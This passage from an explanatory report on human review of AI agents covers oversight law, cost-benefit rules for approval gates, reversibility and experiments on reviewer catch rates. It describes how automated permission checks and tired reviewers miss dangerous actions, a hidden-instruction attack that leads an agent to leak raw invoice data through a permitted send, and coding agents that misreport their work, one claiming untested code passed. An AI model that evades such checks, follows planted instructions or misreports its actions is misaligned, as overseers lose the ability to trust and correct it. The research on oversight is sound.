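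Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. If software matches a passer-by to someone on a watch list, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider the rule disproportionate.

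The word "separately" matters. Suppose each reviewer confirms one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the figure stays at one in five and the second review adds no protection.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *The National Law Review* reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the amendments postpone the high-risk duties. For the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moves from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices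 and lifts, it moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, though not private renting. An agent that studies applicants' income and debts to predict whether they will pay the rent probably evaluates their creditworthiness. A business that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose can become its provider under the Act. If the property company told an ordinary office agent to assess applicants' credit in Dublin, it could therefore have to design the oversight as well as staff it.

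### Decisions reserved for people

Some laws require a person to make the decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

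The ban covers only decisions against the patient. An insurer may still use software to speed up approvals, so doctors can focus on cases where a mistake would leave someone without treatment. The property company could do the same by letting the agent accept applicants who clearly meet its criteria and sending every possible refusal to the lettings officer. Applicants would still face some risk, because wrongly accepting one can mean that another loses the flat, whereas an insurer that approves one treatment does not usually have to refuse another.

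Other states differ in how much they let software decide. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, and to exercise independent medical judgment without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska only prohibits an insurer from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. This raises the same difficulty as "solely" in Article 22, since an insurer could argue that an employee's brief glance gave the denial a second basis.

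Requiring a licensed reviewer rather than just any reviewer guarantees a minimum of relevant knowledge, and a doctor who signs unjustified denials of coverage risks losing the right to practise. But the requirement does not guarantee enough time to review each case, and lawsuits against American insurers allege that doctors signed denials in bulk.

A law can also reserve a decision for a human without requiring that person to hold a licence. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform. A delivery company's software may flag a courier for suspected fraud, but a person has to decide whether to suspend his account. The courier can then ask for a review, and the platform has to reply in writing within two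 weeks.

### When a reviewer counts

In several of these laws, a company's duties depend on whether a human was really involved. In Los Angeles, if a suitable reviewer takes part in each refusal, the technology falls outside California's rules, so applicants get neither the notice nor the opt-out. This gives companies a reason to appoint reviewers, but also to overstate what those reviewers do. How much protection people get therefore depends on how the law defines involvement.

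California's definition is the most precise. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse that output and any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. A clerk who sees only the agent's recommendation does not meet the second condition, even if she has the authority to change the decision.

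UK law is more open. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that classify particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not. This lets the government react quickly to new kinds of agents, but a future government could also lower the standard without a new Act.

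Companies therefore depend on guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. On 31 March 2026 it updated its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), to reflect the new law. The draft was still out for consultation in June, and the ICO intends to withdraw the previous version when the new one is final. It will also use the guidance to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

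The ICO's older guidance on AI warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers will often agree with a good agent, so the second condition is the more useful one. Notes that the lettings officer makes before she sees the agent's recommendation would be good evidence of a genuine assessment.

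These definitions cover some parts of a purpose statement better than others. They require competence, evidence and the power to change the outcome, and the AI Act also describes the failures that oversight should prevent. None of the laws described here sets a minimum time per case, a minimum catch rate or a condition for ending the role. A company can therefore meet every requirement on paper while giving its reviewers an impossible workload. The officer with two minutes for each file would probably fail California's test, because she cannot analyse documents she has no time to read, but a regulator would have to investigate her working day to discover this.

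California's law sets no condition under which insurers could stop using doctors for denials. If an agent came to make fewer mistakes than the doctors who review it, an insurer would still need a doctor for every denial until the legislature changed the law. That is reasonable if the law also exists to make a professional answerable to the patient, but if its only purpose is accuracy, it may eventually require a less accurate process.

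### What the rules mean for the property company

The steps of the agent's work fall under very different rules:

| Step | Does one of these laws call for a person? |
|---|---|
| Refusing an applicant | Yes. In Dublin a person must normally take a meaningful part in the decision. In London the applicant can obtain human intervention afterwards. In Los Angeles the company must offer an opt-out or a human appeal, unless a suitable reviewer already takes part. |
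| Sending an eviction notice | Probably, in Dublin and London, because a valid notice changes the tenant's legal position. A landlord in England also generally needs a court order to remove a tenant who stays. |
| Judging how urgent a reported smell of gas is | Generally not, although British law does require a registered engineer to work on the gas appliance itself. |
| Paying a contractor | No. |
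| Scheduling a repair | No. |
| Writing to a bereaved tenant about arrears | No, unless the letter also communicates a significant decision, such as ending the tenancy. |
| Looking up a lease | No. |

Scheduling a repair uses personal data, such as the tenant's name, address and telephone number, so other data protection duties apply, such as keeping the data accurate and secure. But an engineer's visit on Tuesday instead of Wednesday has no legal effect on the tenant and does not usually affect her significantly, so none of the rules on automated decisions applies. Those rules could apply if the agent began to rank tenants and left some without heating for weeks.

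The law leaves a less obvious gap in payments. Banks in the UK and EU often have to check a customer's identity before an electronic payment, and an employee of the paying company may have to confirm the payment on a phone. This shows that the company authorised the payment, but not that anyone compared the invoice with the quote. No law described here requires a bookkeeper to make that comparison before the company pays.

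A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much of the agent's work could fall outside the legal requirement. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a week, including 120 refusals and five eviction notices. Those 125 calls are 1.25 percent of the total. After the SCHUFA ruling, it would be prudent to include the earlier steps that shaped each decision, such as reading a payslip or calculating a score. With ten such calls for each decision, the share rises to about 14 percent. The other 86 percent consists of bookings, payments, searches and routine letters. A company that only screens tenants would have a far higher share of calls that fall under the requirement.

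For many other agents the share is close to zero. An agent that writes software, tests it and installs it on a company's servers makes no decisions about individuals, so Article 22 would not require a person to approve its commands, even one that could delete a database that took years to build. The AI Act would matter if the agent served as a safety component in, say, an electricity network, but not if it maintained an online shop.

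Other laws still apply in these cases. The owner of the deleted database may sue for breach of contract, and a tenant whom the company left with a gas leak may sue for negligence. Such laws make a company pay for harm but don't require it to put a person at a particular step. It can meet its obligations with a human reviewer, an automated check, a spending limit or an agent that has no access to the dangerous tool.

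The legal requirements also don't depend on whether an action can be reversed. A lettings officer can withdraw a mistaken refusal within the hour if the flat is still empty, yet the law gives the applicant a way to reach a person. A payment to a fraudster may be final within seconds, but the law lets the company decide whether a check beforehand is worth the cost.

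## Calculating when a check before an irreversible action is worth its cost

The company can make that decision with a short calculation. A review before the agent acts is worth having if:

chance of error × catch rate × loss that the review prevents > cost of the review

The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. The cost includes the reviewer's time, any harm from the delay, and the consequences of refusing a correct action.

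An older version of this rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about whether an attendant should have been aboard a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who skips a precaution is liable if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the injury (L). He noted that the probability rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that even an attendant who lives on the barge must go ashore at times. His formula has no catch rate, so it in effect assumes that an attendant on board would always prevent the accident. With approval gates, the catch rate often determines whether the check is worthwhile.

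### A payment that nobody can recall

Suppose the agent pays the company's contractors. One payment in 400 is wrong, and each wrong payment loses the company $20,000, so errors cost an average of $50 per payment if nobody checks. A review takes a bookkeeper three minutes, which costs $2 at $40 an hour. These figures are invented.

If the bookkeeper catches 13.6 percent of wrong payments, each review prevents an average loss of $6.80, more than three times its cost. If she catches 5 percent, it prevents $2.50, only slightly more than its cost. Both rates come from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which paid testers reviewed a coding agent's commands, so they are only illustrative for payments.

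Reviewers also stop some correct payments. If the bookkeeper holds one correct payment in a hundred, and each hold costs $50 in telephone calls and late fees, each review costs about 50 cents more. That cancels the whole gain at the 5 percent catch rate.

The company may not know exactly how often the agent is wrong, but it can calculate the error rate at which a $2 review breaks even. If the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of wrong payments, the review is worth its cost when more than one payment in 1,360 is wrong. If the reviewer catches only 5 percent, more than one in 500 must be wrong. A reviewer who catches fewer errors should therefore check only the riskier payments.

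*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) turns the same reasoning into a rule for the agent. The agent should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error). With the payment figures, the threshold is 99.99 percent, assuming the person is always right. If the person catches only 13.6 percent of errors, the threshold falls to about 99.93 percent.

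An agent that applies this rule needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that language models judge this poorly. They tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and compared each model's accuracy with the accuracy implied by how often it asked for help. The models overestimated their accuracy in about two thirds of 304 comparisons. They then trained one of the smaller models to work through the costs step by step. It made almost perfect choices when the prompt included an accuracy figure, but without that figure it made one up, and only about 84 percent of its choices were right. Because the hard part was estimating the error rate, the company should take that rate from checked past payments and not from the agent's own confidence.

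### When someone can undo the error

The rule counts only the loss that an early review prevents. Suppose the company can recall any wrong payment for $20 and always notices the error in time. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors would then prevent less than one cent of loss per payment, and even a perfect reviewer would prevent only five cents. The company would do better to check the accounts at the end of the week.

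Being able to reverse a payment helps only if somebody notices the error. If one wrong payment in ten goes unnoticed and still loses $20,000, the average error costs $2,018, and the same reviewer prevents about 69 cents of loss per payment. That is still less than the review costs, but it is about a hundred times as much as when every error is noticed.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for calling an action fully restorable. The system must have recorded the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each, to which the examples here add the property company's work:

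| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up a lease | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a draft repair schedule, with the earlier version saved | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Booking an engineer who charges a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing the entry code of a building | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a tenant's payslips to a stranger | Never act alone |

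The classes describe whether someone can undo an action, but not how much harm it does. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this and want companies to assess severity separately. Without that assessment, the policy can become too strict. Any message to an outsider counts as irreversible, so the agent could not tell a tenant when the engineer is coming. The cost rule would allow this message because a wrong time usually does little damage. Sunstein (2008) makes a similar point in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* with the example of a wisdom tooth, whose loss is irreversible but hardly calls for special precautions.

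Sorting actions by reversibility does not necessarily reduce interruptions either. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to recorded agent runs, together with a rule about sending data out after reading it. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have paused the agent 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. In attacks, their system would have paused all 29 of the harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for the simpler rule.

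### Comparing the person with the best alternative

So far the calculation has compared the bookkeeper with no check, but the company could also buy an automated check. Suppose it stops 89 percent of wrong payments, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's check stopped in the same experiment. It would prevent $44.50 of the $50 average loss and leave $5.50 for a person to reduce.

| Arrangement | Loss the reviewer prevents per payment | Gain or loss after the $2 cost |
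|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, catching 13.6% | $6.80 | +$4.80 |
| Reviewer alone, catching 5% | $2.50 | +$0.50 |
| Reviewer alone, catching 13.6%, when undoing an error costs $20 | Less than $0.01 | −$1.99 |
| Reviewer after an automated check, catching 13.6% | $0.75 | −$1.25 |
| Attentive reviewer after an automated check, catching 70% | $3.85 | +$1.85 |

The bookkeeper's check is worth $6.80 when the alternative is no check, well above what it costs. The same check adds only 75 cents over the software the company could use instead, so it costs more than it saves.

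An attentive reviewer may still be worth having, but a five-minute review at $40 an hour costs $3.33, which leaves a gain of about 50 cents. Wrongly holding one correct payment in a hundred would cancel nearly all of that gain.

The last two rows of the table assume that the bookkeeper's errors are independent of the software's. This is probably too generous, because an invoice that looks ordinary enough to get past the software may get past her for the same reason. In Anthropic's experiment, 116 dangerous commands got past the automated check, and the testers stopped only six, or about 5 percent. At that rate, the bookkeeper adds only 28 cents. She would probably do better with evidence that the software lacks, for instance by phoning the contractor on a number from an old contract.

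The software's catch rate isn't constant either. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's check on tasks that made clear what the user wanted but deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. The check missed far more than the 17 percent of bad actions that Anthropic had reported for ordinary use, partly because it did not monitor edits to files. If the payment check stopped only half of the errors in a group of ambiguous payments, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent would prevent an average loss of $3.40 per payment in that group, which is more than her $2 cost.

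The company should therefore sort payments by risk before deciding which to check, rather than apply one average to all of them. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a rule for factories under which a manufacturer inspects either every part or none, depending on the costs. As Papadakis explains, the rule assumes that the process is stable and that the manufacturer has already removed any batches made while something was wrong. If every part carries the same risk, and inspecting one is worth the cost, then so is inspecting the rest. Payments differ in risk, so this reasoning does not apply to them as a single group.

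Suppose 5 percent of payments go to new or changed bank accounts, and these payments contain 40 percent of the errors. One in 50 payments to these accounts is wrong. Even after the automated check, the average loss is $44 per payment, and a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of the remaining errors prevents about $6 of it. For the other payments, she prevents a loss of about 47 cents each. The company should send her the payments to new or changed accounts and let the software handle the rest. Anthropic similarly recommends that people using its own product still review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

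### When waiting is worth something

Sometimes even a perfect reviewer can't tell whether an action is right, because the necessary information hasn't arrived yet. Suppose a tenant has moved out and left boxes behind, and the agent proposes to throw them away. Leave aside the legal rules on abandoned belongings. There is a 5 percent chance that the tenant wants the boxes, in which case the company would owe her $4,000 for destroying them. Throwing them away today costs $200 on average, while storing them for a week costs $50.

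If every tenant who wants her boxes gets in touch within the week, storage saves the company an average of $150. If only half of them do, it saves $50. If the company has no way of hearing from the tenant that week, storage costs it $50. Waiting helps because new information may arrive, so a manager who approves the disposal today adds nothing unless she knows something the agent doesn't. A software timer could delay the disposal without a manager.

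Economists call this benefit option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from related ideas. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the argument for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Sunstein describes their example of a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to loggers. If they preserve the forest now, they can still fell it next year, but they can't undo felling it. While they are still learning what the forest is worth, felling it has an extra cost because it removes a choice they may later want. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing when no further information can resolve the uncertainty.

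Delay can also do irreversible damage. In Sunstein's main example, climate change, waiting for better evidence allows warming to continue, but money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover. He concludes that the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side, so uncertainty and irreversibility don't always favour caution.

The same problem arises when an agent's request waits for approval. If a tenant reports a smell of gas at eleven at night and the agent's call to an emergency engineer waits until the office opens, someone may die. For each approval step, the company has to decide what happens if nobody answers. A payment to a changed bank account should stay on hold, while the call to the engineer should go ahead.

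The gas example also shows a limit of the cost rule, which requires someone to express the loss in money. Sunstein argues that people do not value an endangered species or a friendship on the same scale as money. The same may be true of a home. The company could put $30,000 into the formula for a wrongful eviction, but the figure would hide a moral judgment about what it owes its tenants.

### When reviewers tire

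The calculations above use a fixed catch rate. In practice, the rate may fall as the number of requests rises. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the backlog that builds up when an AI system passes too many cases to people, but assumes that those people never make mistakes, and suggests adding fatigue in future work. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, includes it with this formula:

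r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, C is the number she can handle before tiring, and r is the share of dangerous actions she catches at that point. If C is 25, she catches everything up to the 25th request, 80 percent at the 35th, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 possible actions of a coding agent, such as installing software or deleting files, and labelled 83 of them risky enough to need approval or a block. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer received every action that scored above a threshold. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more requests. Dangerous actions can get through because they score too low to be sent for review, or because the reviewer is too tired to notice them.

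| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending the reviewer fewer actions makes the system safer. When the reviewer's capacity is 25, leaving out about a third of the actions reduces the share of dangerous ones that get through from 57 to 42 percent. A reviewer who tires more slowly should see more actions.

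The result depends on the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges. If a reviewer were equally careless all day, extra requests would waste her time but would not let more dangerous actions through. The formula also leaves out recovery during breaks. It is optimistic to assume that a fresh reviewer is perfect and an exhausted one still catches 20 percent, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6 percent on average.

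The data are also thin. Turan chose mostly difficult actions and was the only person to label them. To estimate how much reviewers would disagree, Turan had an AI model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but AI stand-ins may disagree more or less than people do. A real company therefore shouldn't rely on the percentages in the table. The possibility that extra requests make a reviewer worse at catching errors is more useful, and a company can test it by planting errors early and late in the day.

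If fatigue works roughly as Turan assumes, the cost rule needs another term for how much each request weakens later checks. Suppose the bookkeeper has begun to tire, and each extra request lowers her catch rate by two percentage points for the next 20 payments. After the automated check, each of those payments carries an average loss of $5.50. One unnecessary request then costs $2 of her time and an average of $2.20 in losses she would otherwise have prevented.

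### Making actions easier to undo

Papadakis describes Deming's goal as improving the process until manufacturers could stop inspecting every part, although in several of the examples the factories had not managed this even after a long time. For an agent, one such improvement is to make its errors easier to undo.

The simplest method is to delay the final step. The company could hold each payment for a day and cancel it if the contractor's bank reports that the name and account number do not match. A delay helps only if a person or system checks for errors during that time.

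*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a whole task. The system holds outgoing messages in an outbox and makes file changes in a separate copy. When the agent has finished, the system checks all the steps together before releasing anything. This can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, the agent may properly read a tenant's file, summarise it, and write to a contractor about the repair, but the summary may contain the tenant's medical details.

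Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all of them, controls modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The researchers built the tasks around the risks that Cordon tracks, so it would probably do worse in everyday use. When a task failed, Cordon typically restored the files in about four milliseconds, but it cannot recall a message it has already released.

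Backups make changes to files and records reversible, but restoring them can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then restored the saved copy. This removed the agent's change but also erased the later edit every time. A more careful method kept the later edit if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file alone if they were on the same line so that a person could resolve the conflict.

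The agent's memory needs restoring too. If the company restores last night's repair schedule but the agent's memory still lists the visits as booked, the agent may tell tenants to expect engineers who aren't coming. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a record of what went wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always roll back the agent's context, but only some of the agent's effects on the outside world.

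The agent can take a compensating action for some of those effects. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare such actions in advance and carry them out in reverse order if a task fails. If the property agent has booked an engineer, ordered a part and told the tenant, it would write to the tenant first, then cancel the part, then cancel the visit. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that software services state how long an action remains reversible, and that the earliest deadline apply to a whole chain of actions. If the company has two weeks to return the part but only until noon tomorrow to cancel the engineer, it has until noon tomorrow to undo the whole job.

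A spending limit reduces the loss from a wrong payment but doesn't make the payment reversible. If the agent can pay at most $500 at a time, with larger payments going to the bookkeeper, the average loss per payment is at most $1.25 at the same error rate. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of the errors prevents at most 17 cents of that loss. But forty wrong payments of $500 add up to $20,000, so the company also needs a limit per day and per contractor.

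A trial run lets the company see what the agent would do before it can do any damage. *POLAR* cites ToolEmu, which imitates the agent's tools so that developers can observe risky actions before releasing the agent. The company could run a new payment routine against an imitation bank and compare the resulting payments with the invoices, but the real bank may behave differently. A sandbox, a closed environment where the agent does real tasks with limited access, also limits the damage from mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but says it takes a lot of work, because someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs.

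These measures cost money to build and maintain, but they don't require a person to check every action. If the office makes 5,000 payments a year, reviewing them all costs $10,000 a year, and a one-day hold could well be cheaper. Other actions can't be made reversible. If the agent sends a tenant's payslips to a stranger, the company can't undo the disclosure, so it may do best to give the agent no tool for sending documents to outside addresses.

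## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The cost rule requires a catch rate, which a company can't reliably calculate from its own records because some of the errors its reviewers missed may never have been discovered. In experiments, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they know how many there were and can count how many the reviewers stopped.

### One dangerous command in a long session

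The 13.6 percent catch rate in the payment example comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

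Only 143 testers refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Check blocked the command | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the check let through. If their errors had been independent of the software's, they would have refused about 16.

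Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but people who click quickly have seen more prompts by the time the dangerous one appears, so the late group may also contain more careless people.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was testing its own product and published the result when it made the check the default for most users. Chance is a smaller concern, since with this many testers the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is about two percentage points.

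It is less clear how well the figure applies elsewhere. The testers didn't own the projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. An engineer changing her own company's customer database has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtle error would be harder to spot. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped in this experiment, which we would need to know to apply the cost rule. The study is therefore good evidence about people who click through routine prompts, but it provides little evidence about an expert who reviews one high-stakes change a week, with the documents in front of her and enough time to read them.

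### Shorter tests with more errors

In other experiments on agents, people caught far more. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

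Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of this overreach while allowing 94 percent of the actions the task required. They spent only about eight seconds on each action. Not all of the 40 percent they let through was carelessness, because Yan counted any action the task did not call for as overreach, even one the participant might have welcomed. In this group, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

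For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed ten of the 18 to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The participants then approved 46 percent of the overreach. If the software had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven cases, along with three actions that the user needed. A person who reviews flagged actions can therefore approve legitimate ones that would otherwise be blocked, but can also let harmful ones through.

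In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people who review finished work. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a test in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a silent defect, either breaking a written requirement or failing in an unusual case. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

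The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they are reveals little about whether they have missed a defect. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

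### What the reviewer can see

A reviewer may also miss an error because the request in front of her does not contain it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

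Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
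| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and it is uncertain whether arranging it better helped. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the fourth display's effect compared with the third could plausibly be anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer wrong approvals to four points more. Neither display helped enough when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, reviewers approved seven of 30 forbidden requests with each display. Better evidence still seems cheap, since the fourth display took reviewers 17 seconds longer than the first, which costs about 19 cents at the bookkeeper's $40 an hour.

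*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. An improved display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected.

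The record can also be wrong. One participant in the first of these studies ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with independent logs of their sessions. The agents reported only about one action in eleven, and one reported that all tests had passed although it had never run them. A reviewer who reads only such a report could pay close attention and still approve the work.

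### Rare errors, tired reviewers and plausible machines

The catch rates in these experiments differ widely, and so does the frequency of errors:

| Experiment | How often errors occurred | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session, sometimes after 50 or more others | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two silent defects in six tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest display | Six of 12 requests | 45% |
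| Yan, approval of every action | Seven of 18 actions | 60% |

The reviewers did worst where errors were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but there is good reason to expect it to matter. Someone who finds a problem in every second request learns that careful reading is useful. If one payment in 400 is wrong and the bookkeeper reviews 30 a day, she meets an error about once in 13 working days. On most days, she would get the same result by approving every payment without reading it. Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in routine work.

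In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and over the whole session, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. This evidence is too weak to base a policy on, but it suggests that an alarming incident may not keep reviewers alert for long.

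Approval fatigue adds to the effect of rare errors, because it depends on how many requests a reviewer handles and not only on how many are bad. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the bookkeeper has approved 50 similar payments, the company shouldn't conclude that she considers such payments safe.

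Automation bias can affect even a fresh reviewer. When an agent's recommendations are usually right and come with convincing reasons, she may stop looking for evidence against them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. In a related problem, anchoring, a reviewer who sees the agent's answer before forming her own is more likely to end up near it.

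### Professionals who received discriminatory advice

People can also trust a machine too little. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination, as the AI Act assumes it can. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

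The researchers began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train models that predicted who would make a productive employee or a reliable borrower. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both.

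Between June and August 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with advice which model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well.

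Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory models equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret the results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

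The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model it became a preference for men. The fair models did not remove bias over nationality, partly because people overrode them to suit their own preferences. The reviewers rejected much useful advice, yet discriminatory advice still influenced them. A company that counted how often they disagreed with the model would have thought them more independent than they were.

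In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own idea of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The property company's lettings officer might feel the same pressure if her manager prefers a certain kind of tenant, so her purpose statement should set out the legitimate and illegitimate reasons for departing from the agent's advice.

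The experiment greatly simplified hiring, since adding up numbers stood in for the job and the professionals knew only six things about each applicant. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that points the other way. People picked three of five candidates with the help of simulated AI suggestions, and their choices tended to reproduce the bias in those suggestions. Whether reviewers trust a machine too much or too little seems to depend on the setting, so a company has to test its own reviewers. In both experiments, though, bias in the advice affected the decisions.

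### Whether two judges are better than one

A reviewer can catch some errors and still make the overall result worse by introducing others. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments that made this comparison, published between January 2020 and June 2023.

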